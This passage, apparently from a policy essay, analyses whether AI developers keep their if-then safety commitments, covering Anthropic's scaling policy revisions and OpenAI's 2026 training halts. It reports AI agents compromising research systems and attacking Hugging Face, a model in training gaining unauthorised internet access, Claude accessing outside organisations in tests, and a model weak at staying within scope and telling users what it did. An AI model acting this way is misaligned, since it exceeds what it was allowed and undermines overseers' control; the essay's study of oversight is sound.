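The precautions that the three companies took in 2025 support a more hopeful reading. The companies acted without a new law or a consensus among experts, and Anthropic found the cost reasonable. Precaution therefore worked in the case of the weapons adviser, at least in the sense that the companies took the required action.

No one knows whether it prevented any harm, and Karnofsky himself was uncertain whether Anthropic's work on resisting jailbreaks for these uses had been worth the effort. Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users, because a classifier that blocks dangerous questions will sometimes block an ordinary scientific one. But a company that controls access to its model can relax a classifier if later evidence is reassuring, or tighten it if a trial finds more uplift than expected. A developer that has published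 its model's weights can do neither, so precaution for an open model means withholding the release, which is a far greater sacrifice than adding a classifier.

In the reflections METR published, Righetti separates when a company should start building a safeguard from when the safeguard must work reliably. Classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to show danger would need months more to respond. Building them early also gives the company time to make them block fewer harmless questions. A commitment could therefore require developers to start work when they suspect danger and reserve the most expensive steps for stronger evidence.

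The parties would have to define that stronger evidence beforehand. The laboratory trial makes this easier because researchers now have a measured success rate for novices without AI. A commitment could, for example, make certain protections compulsory if AI raises that rate by 15 percentage points in a new trial, a figure Righetti uses to illustrate a larger effect. Sceptics and worriers could argue about the threshold before anyone knew the result.

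This approach is much less promising for AI that speeds up AI research. Few companies would accept the required security on suspicion alone, and a trial could take so many months to organise and run that its results come too late.

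## Whether developers stop when their own conditions are met

A clear threshold and a decisive test do not help if the developer continues anyway. When a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready, the developer can stop as promised, break the promise openly, rewrite it, or deny that the model has reached the threshold. A developer that considers only its own interests will stop if stopping serves them better than the other three options.

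Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose 10 in penalties and trust by openly breaking its promise to pause, 4 by rewriting the promise, and 3 by denying that its model had reached the threshold, allowing for the chance that someone proves the denial false. The company will accept a delay if it would lose only 2 by waiting, but if it would lose 20, it will deny reaching the threshold. Doubling the penalty for an open breach won't change that, because denial will still be the company's best option. The company will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 20 by any of the three ways of avoiding the delay.

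Companies use the word "commitment" for statements that bind them to very different degrees. A binding promise prevents a developer from changing course later, even if it wants to, and usually requires a law, a contract or an outside body that can block the change. A developer can miss a public goal, but it will be embarrassed if it does. A statement of present intention describes only what the developer currently plans, and it can change those plans without breaking its word. Much of the argument about Anthropic's policy is over which of these it was.

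### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic worded the first version of its policy as a binding commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its protections fell behind its models. According to GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent it.

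The second version, from October 2024, kept the pause but widened the exception. A clause quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

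No outside body enforced either version, and Anthropic made smaller changes easily. In its version history, Anthropic reports that its review of its first year under the policy found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, because nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them.

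A more important change came in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote so that its level 3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment settled the dispute among Anthropic's staff about what the standard meant, in favour of the less demanding interpretation. That interpretation may well have been the sensible one, but Anthropic adopted it just before activating the level 3 protections that same month.

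### The pressure to deny a threshold

A company has more to gain by denying that a model has crossed a threshold when the required response would do the company more harm. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic over the thresholds above level 3, which the company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing within two years. Announcing that a model had crossed one could have severely damaged the company, and he saw little benefit to the public. He also felt pressure to conclude that the protections were on track.

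The level 3 safeguards had given staff a difficult but achievable target. Those for the higher levels seemed so hard to achieve that, in Karnofsky's account, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Overly demanding requirements had therefore weakened the work on mitigations as well as the assessment of risk.

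On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for AI research. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals. The company also said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include that threshold.

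Karnofsky had started pushing for the new policy a year earlier, so it was not a reaction to Opus 4.6. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company reached a finding honestly or because it was convenient, and a company's denial is weaker evidence when an admission would do it serious harm.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI compared Version 3.0 with the earlier versions.

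| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 protections, with higher levels to follow | Keep at least the level 3 protections whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
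| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks are acceptably low, starting at the level of an entry-level researcher | Pursue the relevant published goals, starting when AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Public reporting | Mainly about individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including internal models that add significant risk |

The public goals are in a new document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls them "ambitious but achievable" and says that they are not hard commitments, but that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's protections that were more effective and no more expensive.

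Karnofsky argued that these commitments had always worked mainly through embarrassment. He thought the level 3 work had succeeded because everyone at Anthropic knew that the company had set a public goal and that its leaders supported the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance.

He also thought rigid promises could do harm. A company that promises the wrong protection may have to neglect a better one, and staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He did not rule out a pause by Anthropic alone, and had written privately about when one might be right. But he expected some rivals to see such a pause as an opportunity, and he was not confident that he could specify the right circumstances in advance.

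Anthropic could have waited to change its policy until a model met the conditions for a pause, but Karnofsky thought that would look worse. Other companies would conclude that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. This is a good argument for changing the policy early, but it also implies that Anthropic would have abandoned the pause once the conditions were met, as critics of voluntary commitments had predicted.

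Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The trust's new powers make it slightly harder for Anthropic to judge its own work, but none of the three revisions restored the promise to pause.

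A company should be more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold when doing so would require less of it. Yet in August Anthropic denied that it had reached the AI research threshold, even though admitting it would only have obliged the company to pursue goals it had already published. Cotra later doubted Anthropic's finding. This suggests that pressure from the policy is not the only reason companies and outsiders disagree.

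### The charge of broken promises

Critics accused Anthropic of presenting a promise as binding, benefiting from people's trust in it, and then treating it as a statement of intention. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Some employees had said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka excluded Karnofsky from this criticism because Karnofsky's comments to him had been consistent.

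Mowshowitz made a similar case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought people had relied on the promises and that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He rejected the idea that removing the pause was a natural revision of a living document, because the pause was why many people had accepted the policy as a compromise. He wanted Anthropic to replace the word "committed" with "intending".

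The written evidence partly supports them. In the old exchange about Anthropic's pause conditions, Hubinger quoted the company's commitment to pause. He later said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his words, though a reader could reasonably have taken more from them.

The most persuasive evidence comes from Anthropic's own employees. Drake Thomas, who supported the new policy, wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. He said this was poor judgment that deserved criticism, and he included himself. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but that doesn't address the complaint about what its staff led people to believe.

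Anthropic, however, rewrote its policy before it had declared that any model met the condition for a pause. It did not train or release a model while the policy required it to pause. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he criticised the company for making promises it would not keep. Mowshowitz likewise preferred an early admission to a quiet change on the day of a release. Neither argued that Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would.

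Two researchers at GovAI described three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind its rivals, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They thought the ​second option would tempt Anthropic to claim that its own models added little risk, and that the third was best. They disliked the change at first but came to support it because of the new reports and goals, particularly since no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

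They still had serious concerns. They thought Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a published report would cause much less outcry than breaking a promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. They argued that if Anthropic believed only collective action could solve the problem, it should have campaigned harder for regulation.

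Rewriting its commitment brought Anthropic bad headlines and lost it trust among people who follow AI safety closely, but a pause that might have lasted years would have hurt the company far more.

### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

OpenAI retained its written promise to halt, and one of its models met the condition for halting in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development.

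OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

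This promise had a large gap, because OpenAI had not yet written the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, pointed out that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Until that update, the company decided both when a halt would start and what terms would end it.

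On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It introduced stricter security requirements and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused. The finding about Astra had also led OpenAI to require monitoring whenever the model was used with tools, rather than only in training and evaluation. OpenAI estimated that monitoring raised the computing cost of the activity it covered by about 20 percent. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president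 of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise applied. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until it had specified a full Critical standard. On a looser reading, either the halt did not yet apply, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out the capability, or the new security requirements already served as the standard. The framework's wording allows the looser reading, since it ties the halt to a model that has the capability. The case is another example of the grey zone, and OpenAI's response fell between a full halt and carrying on as before.

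OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) settled the question of Astra's capability on 1 September, designating the model as Critical and judging its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. Astra was therefore never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate. OpenAI had strengthened those safeguards in the meantime, so the delay had some benefit. But a developer that decides when to announce a finding can also wait until the finding would do little to restrict it.

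OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, while the older model tried in 56 percent of runs. But in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differed, so both results may be accurate, but they show that whether safeguards are judged sufficient depends heavily on who decides.

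OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a month after first saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

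### Halts after agents acted without authorisation

Models' actions prompted the other halts of 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that month. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

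OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In its August statement, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In its September account, it linked the two-week pause more directly to the attack, saying it had paused after the incident to strengthen the systems used for training.

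OpenAI later described that pause as putting a commitment "into action". It had committed to respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The commitment did not specify a capability, test or required protection, so nobody outside the company could have used it to predict the pause. Under the 2025 framework, if OpenAI found evidence that its safeguards were failing, it would check the information and review the safeguards. OpenAI therefore did more after the attack than the framework specifically required.

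OpenAI stopped again after an incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access. Mint reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds.

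That pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's own agents attacked its research environment, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. It announced the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

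OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to make public in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. Astra was not the model involved in the incident of 20 September.

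On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misaligned model before the release of one this capable, but it set no public score that the model had to meet for staying within scope. The decision to hold the model back resembles an if-then commitment without a published threshold.

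Anthropic also stopped some work. In July it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Six months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause, so it was using the freedom to pause that it had stated in April.

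| Halt | Was a condition written beforehand? | Did the event meet it? | What stopped, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI after the July incidents | Only general language about unacceptable risk | OpenAI judged that it did | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August |
| OpenAI's work on Astra, from 7 August | Yes, the Critical threshold | Possibly on 7 August; confirmed on 1 September | Work below the new security standard, until it complied |
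| OpenAI after the September incident | Only general language about unacceptable risk | OpenAI judged that it did | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A general requirement for sufficient safeguards, with no published score | OpenAI judged that the model fell short | The release, still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | No promise to pause since February | Not applicable | External cyber evaluations and some training environments, several weeks |

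### Whether thresholds or incidents did the work

Incidents caused the broadest halts in training. The Critical threshold had a narrower effect: it led OpenAI to restrict work on one model, delay parts of its development and release, and limit access to its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI said its changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That is plausible, because the two events came within weeks of each other and each made the other more alarming. But the September pause followed only an incident, and it covered OpenAI's most capable models generally.

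The opening example helps explain the difference. A company can argue for months about whether a test shows a dangerous capability, but it can hardly deny that its agents have broken into another company. Carrying on unchanged would also risk a second break-in, followed by lawsuits and government investigations. Stopping was a comparatively small sacrifice because the repairs took days or weeks. None of these halts tested whether a developer would stop for years, as Karnofsky feared the higher levels of Anthropic's old policy would require.

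He had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. OpenAI did slow down by itself, and said this greatly set back its research, but it did so mostly for reasons other than its policy. His prediction has held up better than the hope that a written threshold would stop a company before anything went wrong.

The incidents have since led to new written conditions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning. It said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk is acceptable. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, and it trained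 its leading models without live internet access. These rules put more of the burden of proof on the developer than a capability threshold does. But OpenAI still conducts the reviews and can rewrite the rules, so they will bind it only as long as it would rather stop than change them.
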